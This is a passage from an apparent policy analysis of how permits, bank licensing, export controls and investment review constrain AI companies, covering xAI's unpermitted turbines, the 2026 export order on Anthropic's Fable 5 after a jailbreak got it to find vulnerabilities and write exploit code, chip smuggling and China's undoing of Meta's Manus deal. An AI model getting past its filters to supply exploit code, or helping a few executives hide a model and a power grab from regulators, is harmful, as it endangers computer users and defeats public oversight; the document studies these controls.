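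Opponents answer that most purchases of unrelated companies do no harm. A rich buyer may rescue a failing manufacturer, and investors are more willing to fund a start-up if they can later sell it. Opponents also worry about giving officials a vague power to decide which owners are too influential. The record of CFIUS supports that worry. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it five months later in return for a "golden share" that gives the government a veto over some of the company's decisions. A president with the same power over domestic mergers could demand favours from AI companies or reward their support.

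A fixed limit on size would leave less room for favouritism than a public-interest test. It would have to count a buyer's purchases together, since a rich buyer could otherwise stay under the limit by buying many medium-sized companies. It would also stop some harmless deals, so the case for it depends on how likely it is that a few AI companies will become rich enough to buy companies across the whole economy.

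Even a strict limit on buying other companies would not apply to a company that grows without buying any. US law punishes companies that get or keep a monopoly by excluding competitors, but in 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished this from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". If the four executives' model designed better robots than anyone else could, their company could build its own factories and take most of the market without a merger to report to regulators, though it would still need land, electricity and permission to build.

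## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis: permits and licences

The law requires many businesses to get a permit or licence before they build, operate or sell something. Licensing is meant to be an advance check, but a company can sometimes start without the licence and argue about it later. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, ran data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, on gas turbines that had no air permits. The company and its regulators said the turbines didn't need permits. Opponents sued, and in October 2026 a federal judge rejected a central part of xAI's defence.

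### Turbines first, permits later

xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, began operating in June 2024. The company built it in 122 days and doubled it in 92 more, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* The grid could not supply enough electricity that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines.

The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported in August that the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, did not require them for temporary turbines. Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days, according to Fortune (2025). Federal rules contain a similar 12-month limit for "nonroad engines", which include portable generators. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights organisation NAACP, replied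 that the exemption does not apply to turbines.

xAI applied for a permit in early 2025, about six months after the turbines started running, as Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The county approved 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, and the NAACP (2025) appealed two weeks later.

By then xAI was building a second data centre, Colossus 2. It is also in Memphis, but its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator. On 25 July 2025, an xAI vice president told Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality that the company could run turbines there without permits. The department agreed four days later, because each turbine would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) reproduces this correspondence. The first three turbines were on the site by 1 August.

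The table compares the building and permit timetables. The turbine counts up to March 2026 come from the NAACP's complaint, and the July 2026 count comes from Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

| Date | Turbines on site | Turbines with air permits |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 16 in Memphis (105 megawatts) | None |
| March 2025 | 35 in Memphis (421 megawatts) | None, though xAI had applied |
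| July 2025 | Dozens in Memphis | 15 in Memphis |
| December 2025 | 27 in Southaven (495 megawatts) | None in Southaven, though xAI had applied |
| March 2026 | At least 27 in Southaven | 41 permanent turbines, which xAI had yet to build |
| July 2026 | 69 temporary turbines in Southaven (1,775 megawatts) | The same 41, and none of the 69 |

Mississippi took more than seven months to review the permit for the permanent plant, according to xAI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*. If xAI had waited for the permit, it could not have begun installing turbines in Southaven until March 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had at least 830 megawatts of server power by June 2026.

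Customers paid for this speed. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes a contract under which Google would pay xAI $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026. If xAI failed to deliver the chips by the end of September, Google could end the contract after a one-month grace period.

### The lawsuit and the defence

The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to build a major source of air pollution without a permit. The permit requires the best available pollution controls, which are expensive to add later. Nitrogen oxides are a main cause of smog, and the NAACP estimates that the first 27 Southaven turbines could release roughly 1,700 tons of them each year. The permit for the 41 permanent turbines, which will generate more than twice as much electricity, allows about 423 tons a year, or roughly a tenth as much per megawatt.

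In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new emission standards for turbines. It noted that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources, which the NAACP took as confirmation that the exemption had never existed. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee also cited the EPA's statement. xAI had 27 turbines in Southaven in January and 69 by July.

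The Act lets private citizens sue over violations, which matters when the regulator has sided with the company. The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked the court in May to stop the turbines. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that in June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, with support from Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. xAI later told an appeals court that the US military was using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to choose targets in a current conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

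On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the case. Eleven days later she also refused xAI's request to dismiss it, ruling that the turbines were not exempt "mobile sources". She found that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that this view did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether xAI had violated the Act (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

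xAI has a reasonable argument against a heavy penalty, since it asked the Mississippi regulator before installing anything there and received a written answer. Judges setting Clean Air Act penalties consider good faith, though they also consider how much the violator gained. The argument that the turbines were legal is weaker. A federal standard for gas turbines expressly says that a stationary turbine may be mounted on a vehicle for portability, and xAI had known since the Memphis dispute that lawyers contested the exemption.

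The company also says that air quality near the site meets federal standards and that it is fitting pollution controls to its temporary turbines. It must remove all 69 of them by July 2027 under an order it agreed with Mississippi. In November, the state's Permit Board rejected a challenge to the permit for the 41 permanent turbines that will replace them, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*. No court order to stop the temporary turbines was publicly known in early December.

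### Why the permit did not stop xAI

The turbines were easy to find. Opponents photographed them from aircraft and used thermal cameras to show which were running. The exact number was harder to learn. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, July 2026) took its count from regulators' emails, and that count was already out of date. But the regulators had known about the plan before the first turbine reached Southaven. In the deterrence formula, p, the chance of detection, was close to one, and the difficulty lay in q, the chance of successful enforcement.

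The fines are also small compared with the revenue at stake. The Clean Air Act allows up to $124,426 a day per violation, or about $45 million a year. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts from the first 27 turbines could support $5 billion to $6 billion of annual revenue. Even if a court treated each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion a year. Profit would be lower than revenue, but a company racing its competitors might well accept the fines. An order to switch off the turbines would cost xAI much more.

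A smaller, similar case arose at the same site. Mississippi requires a permit before construction to keep rain from washing debris and chemicals into rivers. At a meeting in July 2026, officials learned that xAI's subsidiary had begun building on about 30 acres while its applications were pending, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). SpaceX told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, which would add about 0.03% to the expected $20 billion cost of the data centre planned there.

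In September 2025, the EPA also loosened its limits on early construction, saying in guidance that companies could build the parts of a plant that emit no pollution before receiving an air permit. This saves time, but a company may have spent billions by the time officials decide on the permit, which makes it harder for them to refuse.

### Why a bank has to wait

Taking deposits from the public without authorisation is a federal crime in the United States. An unlicensed bank would also lack deposit insurance and direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment system, so few customers would trust it with their money. A founder can rent offices and write software before officials approve the bank, but it cannot start business until they do.

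Erebor Bank, which serves technology companies, took eight months to get a national charter. Its founders include Palmer Luckey, who also co-founded the weapons maker Anduril, and its backers include Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. The founders applied in June 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, gave conditional approval in October, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation approved deposit insurance in December, and the final charter followed in February 2026. That is quick for a new bank, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused regulators of rushing the approval for rich supporters of President Trump. Still, Erebor could not take deposits while it waited, whereas xAI installed 27 turbines in Southaven in less than five months without waiting for an air permit.

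Buying an existing bank also requires approval. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone acquiring 25% of a bank's voting shares must give the bank's federal regulator 60 days' notice. The duty often begins at 10%, for example if the bank's shares are publicly traded. The regulator can block the purchase because of the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity, or because it would harm competition.

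Suppose the four executives each buy 9% of a listed bank. Each stays below 10%, but the regulator adds together the shares of people who act in concert, so it would treat the four as one buyer with 36%. They would have to disclose their finances and personal histories, even if no public register named them as owners.

A separate law, the Bank Holding Company Act, generally bars a company that controls a bank from owning ordinary commercial businesses, so an AI developer could not buy a normal bank and go on selling software. The Act has exceptions, notably for industrial banks, a type of lender that commercial companies such as carmakers may own. It also regulates companies rather than individuals, so it might not stop the developer's executives from buying a bank in their own names.

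Bank regulators can be deceived about who is in control. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a Washington banking company, later called First American, after they assured it that the international bank BCCI would not control the company. BCCI was secretly behind much of the purchase, and the Federal Reserve did not order it to give up its shares until 1991.

### Licences in four other industries

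The four executives would face other licensing rules if they moved into finance, telecommunications, defence or heavy industry. The times in the table are typical, and difficult cases can take much longer.

| Permission | What triggers it | Usual time | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment adviser registration | Managing other people's investments for pay, usually above $100 million | 45 days | False statements, certain convictions and past violations |
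| Broker registration | Trading securities for customers | Up to about six months | The same, plus too little capital or poor supervision |
| Telecoms licence transfer | Taking control of a company with phone, satellite or broadcast licences | About six months, often longer for foreign buyers | Harm to the public interest, bad character or risky foreign ownership |
| Facility security clearance | Needing classified information for a contract | Several months to more than a year | Foreign control that safeguards cannot fix, or managers who cannot get clearance |
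| Grid connection | Asking a utility for a very large supply | One year to several years | Too little generating or line capacity, or refusal to pay for upgrades |

The two financial registrations protect customers, so they do not restrain executives who invest only their own money. A brokerage firm also needs approval from FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, which asks for at least 30 days' notice before someone acquires 25% of an existing firm.

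In telecommunications, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides whether a transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Foreign investors generally need its permission to own more than 25% of the parent of a broadcaster or phone company with radio licences. Security agencies can take 120 days to review a foreign application and another 90 if they have serious concerns. China Mobile's US subsidiary applied in 2011 to offer international phone services, and the FCC refused in 2019.

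A defence company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility clearance, and its senior managers need personal clearances. Courts rarely second-guess a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. This gives the government great power over anyone who wants to use a lead in AI for classified military work, though a developer can still sell unclassified products without a clearance.

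A grid connection is a strong advance check because the utility controls the equipment. In the Memphis area, the Tennessee Valley Authority's board must approve any customer that wants more than 100 megawatts, and it approved 150 megawatts for xAI in November 2024. xAI could not take that electricity early, but it could generate its own with gas turbines, without waiting for the grid or an air permit.

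### Who looks at the people in charge

Bank regulators, security-clearance officials and the FCC look most closely at applicants' character and who controls them, the FCC especially when the buyer is foreign. Broker registration combines checks on people with checks on capital and procedures, while adviser registration mostly looks for past misconduct. Air permits and grid connections depend on engineering, whoever the applicant is. For example, Mississippi's board upheld xAI's turbine permit three months after the state had cited the company's subsidiary for building without stormwater permits.

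One advantage of technical tests is that officials who may consider only emissions have less room to punish critics or reward friends. The FCC's public-interest test gives it broad discretion. In 2025 the FCC allowed Skydance to buy Paramount, the owner of the broadcaster CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias at CBS News.

Character tests mainly concern an applicant's past. If the four executives earned their fortune legally, they would probably pass them all, because having the best AI model is not a sign of bad character. Each official also decides about only one industry, and would not normally ask whether the same four people should own a bank, a satellite network and a power plant.

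### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Economists have long objected that licences help companies that already have them. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The objection also applies to AI, because a leading developer can pay for lawyers and withstand a year's delay, while a new company may run out of money.

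xAI was itself a newcomer. It was founded in 2023, years after OpenAI and Google's AI laboratories, and waiting for the grid might have left it permanently behind. The Greater Memphis Chamber praised the city's "business-friendly regulatory environment" when the county approved the 15 turbines. But xAI's competitors also need air permits for their power plants, and a newcomer that skips them gains an advantage over companies of any age that wait. The people who live near the turbines bear part of the cost.

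The evidence from banking is mixed. The United States gained more than 100 new banks a year from 1990 to 2008, but fewer than two a year from 2009 to 2013. The Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy could explain at least three quarters of the fall. Regulation may account for much of the rest.

Firm deadlines would reduce the harm to newcomers while keeping regulatory review. Under the Change in Bank Control Act, a buyer may take control of a bank if the regulator neither objects nor extends its review within 60 days. A similar deadline for air permits would have given xAI less reason to start before it had a permit, although the regulator would need enough engineers to review applications in time.

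## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models: export controls

Export control law requires companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used this law to restrict access to specific AI models for the first time. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department barred foreigners from using them without a licence, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

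### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests. The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past those filters. The timeline comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and other press reports.

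| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the licence requirement |
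| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 15 June | Talks in Washington end without a deal |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Lutnick's order covered foreigners everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, but it left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic blocked access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

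The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release (both accounts are in Axios' *They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

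Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Many cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. The government has published no technical evidence of its own, so the charge of recklessness is hard to support from the public record. Officials may, however, have evidence they cannot release.

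Anthropic sent a technical team to Washington and trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

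Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Microsoft had used its position at OpenAI to negotiate better contracts. Amazon instead took its warning to the government, and the models were offline about a day later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

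### How export licences work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items, such as advanced chips, and specifies which countries each item can't be exported to without a licence. An unlisted item can still need a licence if it is going to an embargoed country or blacklisted company, or if it is for a forbidden purpose such as making nuclear weapons.

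An exporter applies to BIS for a licence. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and is supposed to decide within 90 days. Exporting without a required licence can bring a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, whom export law treats like citizens.

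BIS can act without a public rule by sending one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. The bureau has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter, but it covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

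### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes Russia and China. That rule seems a poor basis for an order that also excluded a British hospital or a French student. He also cited a provision of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technology.

An even more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model; they send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an answer reveals neither. The essay compares a model to object code, the form of ordinary software that computers run. BIS does not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the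 source code from it.

The government's best reply is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because export rules cover information needed to develop certain hacking tools and a model might supply it. Rozenshtein (2026) makes this argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but points out that the case for banning all foreign use then depends on how badly the filters work. Lutnick's letter did not single out any such answers.

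BIS's earlier advice also weakens the legal case for the order, because the bureau had said since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it. The order was therefore probably lawful as applied to the few foreign employees who handled the model's weights, but doubtful as applied to ordinary users.

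No court has decided the question. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual rules on public notice and judicial review, so a judge cannot strike down an order merely because it is unreasonable. A challenger must show that officials went beyond the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring a license to export encryption source code violated free speech, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules.

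Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and argued that the order exceeded the Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, and a lawsuit could have kept its best models offline much longer than 18 days.

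### The weights rule that BIS never enforced

The government had briefly planned a general rule for models. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It put a model's weights on the control list if the developer kept them private and training had used 10²⁶ or more computing operations. California later adopted almost the same threshold in SB 53.

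Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and refuse most others. An exception let many companies based in those 18 countries receive the weights without a licence. The rule did not cover weights that anyone can download.

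Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. BIS formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026.

No entry on the control list now covers model weights as such. A developer can therefore generally send them to a data centre in Germany or Brazil without a licence, unless the recipient or purpose triggers a licence requirement or BIS has imposed one by letter. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

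| Act | Is an export licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| Sending closed weights to an ally | Generally no |
| Sending closed weights to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company | Generally yes |
| Letting a foreigner use a model on American servers | Generally no, though Lutnick's letter briefly required one |
| Selling advanced AI chips to China | Yes |
| Selling advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that serves Chinese companies | Yes, above a size threshold |
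| Letting an American use an unreleased model in the United States | No |

The end of the Diffusion Rule left a large gap in export controls on owners who send their own model weights to foreign partners. A thief who sends weights abroad can still be prosecuted for stealing a trade secret, but that law doesn't cover these owners because they aren't stealing anything.

### Chips and data centres abroad

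The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed part of this policy. It had refused most licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China, and it now considers each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese AI laboratories from buying the H200, to support domestic chipmakers.

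A Chinese developer could also rent American chips in a third country. BIS's old advice on remote computing allowed this even where the developer could not have bought the chips. On 19 November 2026 BIS partly restricted such rentals with a new rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them:

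12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

BIS adds together data centres that work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting the chips between two buildings. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think sellers there are more likely to pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt from that extension, so an American developer could still build data centres in Malaysia.

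The rule leaves most of the 2009 advice in place. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), also by Wiley, explains that the rule controls the chips in the data centre and does not declare remote access itself an export. The rule therefore has a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's letter, since nobody disputes that a chip crossing a border is an export.

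### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders can measure. Court cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

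The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

BIS had $122 million for enforcement when Kessler asked Congress in July to raise that to $301 million. The reported Megaspeed deals were worth nearly 100 times the $122 million. The maximum fines are fairly high compared with the profits. If a dealer buys chips for $10 million and resells them in China for $15 million, the gain G is $5 million. A civil penalty F of twice the sale price would be $30 million, so p × q × F exceeds G if p × q is above one sixth. The weakness is in p, because customs officers can't tell from a server who will eventually use it, and inspectors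 can visit only a few of the foreign buildings where chips are supposed to be.

Chip controls may also have encouraged China to build its own industry. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) argues that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. The warning is fair, but a narrower gap does not show that the controls failed, since Chinese developers might have caught up faster with unlimited chips.

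### One official's discretion

Despite its legal problems, the June order worked faster than any other measure in the cases so far. It took effect three days after the models' release, before anyone had reported a harmful attack using the jailbreak. But it came too late to constrain the release itself, because hundreds of millions of people could already use Fable 5.

The government acted quickly because it left out most of the usual procedure. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. On 26 June, Lutnick chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick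 what evidence he had, whether he had tested rival models by the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

An official with this power could use it to punish a critic. Some observers suspected this had happened to Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already excluded it from military work after a dispute over contract terms. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. The evidence is mixed. Amazon's warning could explain the order without the dispute, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But officials did not issue a similar formal order for other models that Anthropic says could do the same things.

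The opposite danger is favouritism. A developer on good terms with the administration might never receive a letter, and its customers might be the first on the approved list. While the list of 26 June was in force, the order itself gave the few approved organisations a lead in AI capability, because their competitors could not use the model.

The power to send such letters also makes other rules less voluntary. An executive order of 2 June invites but does not require developers to let the government test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they decline. This pressure may be useful while Congress has passed no law on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Without such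 a law, developers cannot tell in advance what would get their models banned.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order also taught foreign customers that they can lose access to American AI overnight. They point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have built the model long before the order, so only the marketing can have been a response. Still, a foreign hospital or bank now has a good reason to keep a second AI supplier.

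### Why the four executives could carry on

If the Commerce Department sent the same letter to the four executives' company about its unreleased model, the executives could keep using the model in the United States, provided they are American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not sort its customers by nationality, but an employer knows which of its staff are foreign. The executives could remove those employees' access and keep using the model to trade, design robots or plan election campaigns.

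This would hurt the company's research. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, though the order would exclude fewer because many are citizens or permanent residents. But it would also leave fewer witnesses to a scheme. In the earlier example of 40 people who might each report one, removing half of them before they learned of it would cut the chance of a report from about 87% to about 64%.

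The department would also have to know that the model existed. Amazon could test Fable 5 as a customer because it had been on sale for three days, but nobody outside the company can test a model that the executives keep to themselves. SB 53 requires risk summaries to be sent to California's emergency office, but it does not require anyone to send them to BIS.

Export controls would restrain the executives more if their plans depended on foreigners, for example if they wanted to sell the model overseas, hire engineers who lack permanent residence, or send the weights to the German robot manufacturer they had bought. An official could forbid any of these in an afternoon. Moving the whole company to a country with friendlier laws would raise the same problem, because the executives would have to export the model.

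## Meta's purchase of Manus: choosing and changing jurisdiction

A company that dislikes one country's law can move to another, but the first country may still be able to undo its deals. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved to Singapore earlier that year. Four months later China ordered the companies to undo the deal, and they obeyed.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

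Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. The agent runs on language models that other companies train. A paper in the legal guide Chambers traces its history. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect, which Xiao Hong founded in 2022, developed the first version, and a Singapore company of the same name followed in about 2023. After the agent's release in March 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million.

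The United States restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies, so the Treasury looked into Benchmark's investment in Manus. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*, American lawyers argued that the restrictions did not apply, because Manus had a parent company in the Cayman Islands and kept its data outside China. By July, Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

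Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. Press estimates put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said Manus would shut down its operations in China (Fortune, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce said ten days later that it would assess the deal under rules on exports, data and investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and a co-founder, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them and told them not to leave the country, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* described the instruction as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the ministry said it was not aware of it.

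On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and told everyone involved to withdraw. The order was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems by June. In August Manus told its users that it was independent again and would delete some of their data. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent, at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had offered, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. By then Xiao was free to travel again, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

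### The law behind the order

China's current rules for reviewing foreign investments for threats to national security date from 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a foreign buyer must notify the government before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. The review has up to three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. They can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and nobody can appeal the decision. The review is meant to happen in advance, but in this case the order came after Meta had begun to absorb Manus.

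Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one. But the Chinese rules also cover "indirect" investment in China, and the order referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in any company. The paper in Chambers infers that officials treated Manus as one continuing project that had begun in China, whichever company now owned it. This is plausible, but the order gave no reasons, so other founders cannot tell how much past activity in China would bring their own companies under the rules.

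Zhou also thinks the deal raised serious concerns under China's technology export controls, but the evidence for that is weaker. The most relevant entry on the control list covers AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and no authority has publicly found that Manus broke an export rule.

China soon gave itself clearer powers. Regulations in force since 1 July 2026 let the government unwind completed overseas deals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The regulations also forbid companies to transfer prohibited technology by sending technical staff to work abroad. The Asia Pacific Foundation says fines can reach 10% of a deal's value, or $250 million for a $2.5 billion purchase. It expects cautious companies to ask for approval first, which would give the government control without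 intervening.

### What the move did and did not change

Moving to Singapore helped Manus win foreign money and customers, and the company still operates there. But the move did not free the founders to sell to an American buyer. China could still reach them because they went to Beijing when officials summoned them.

China could also put pressure on Meta. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies use them to advertise to foreigners. Meta earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024, several times what it was paying for Manus. The Asia Pacific Foundation thinks this is probably why Meta gave way. China therefore did not need a court in Singapore to enforce the order.

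The order was less effective at recovering technology. Meta could return the company and separate the computer systems, but its engineers kept whatever they had learned. Meta later released its own AI agent, though nobody has shown that it uses anything from Manus.

Manus may develop closer ties to China as a result. It has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong stock market listing, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The listing process will not begin before 2027. A founder who hopes to raise money in China later has a strong reason to obey Beijing now, wherever the company is based.

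### Four things a company can move

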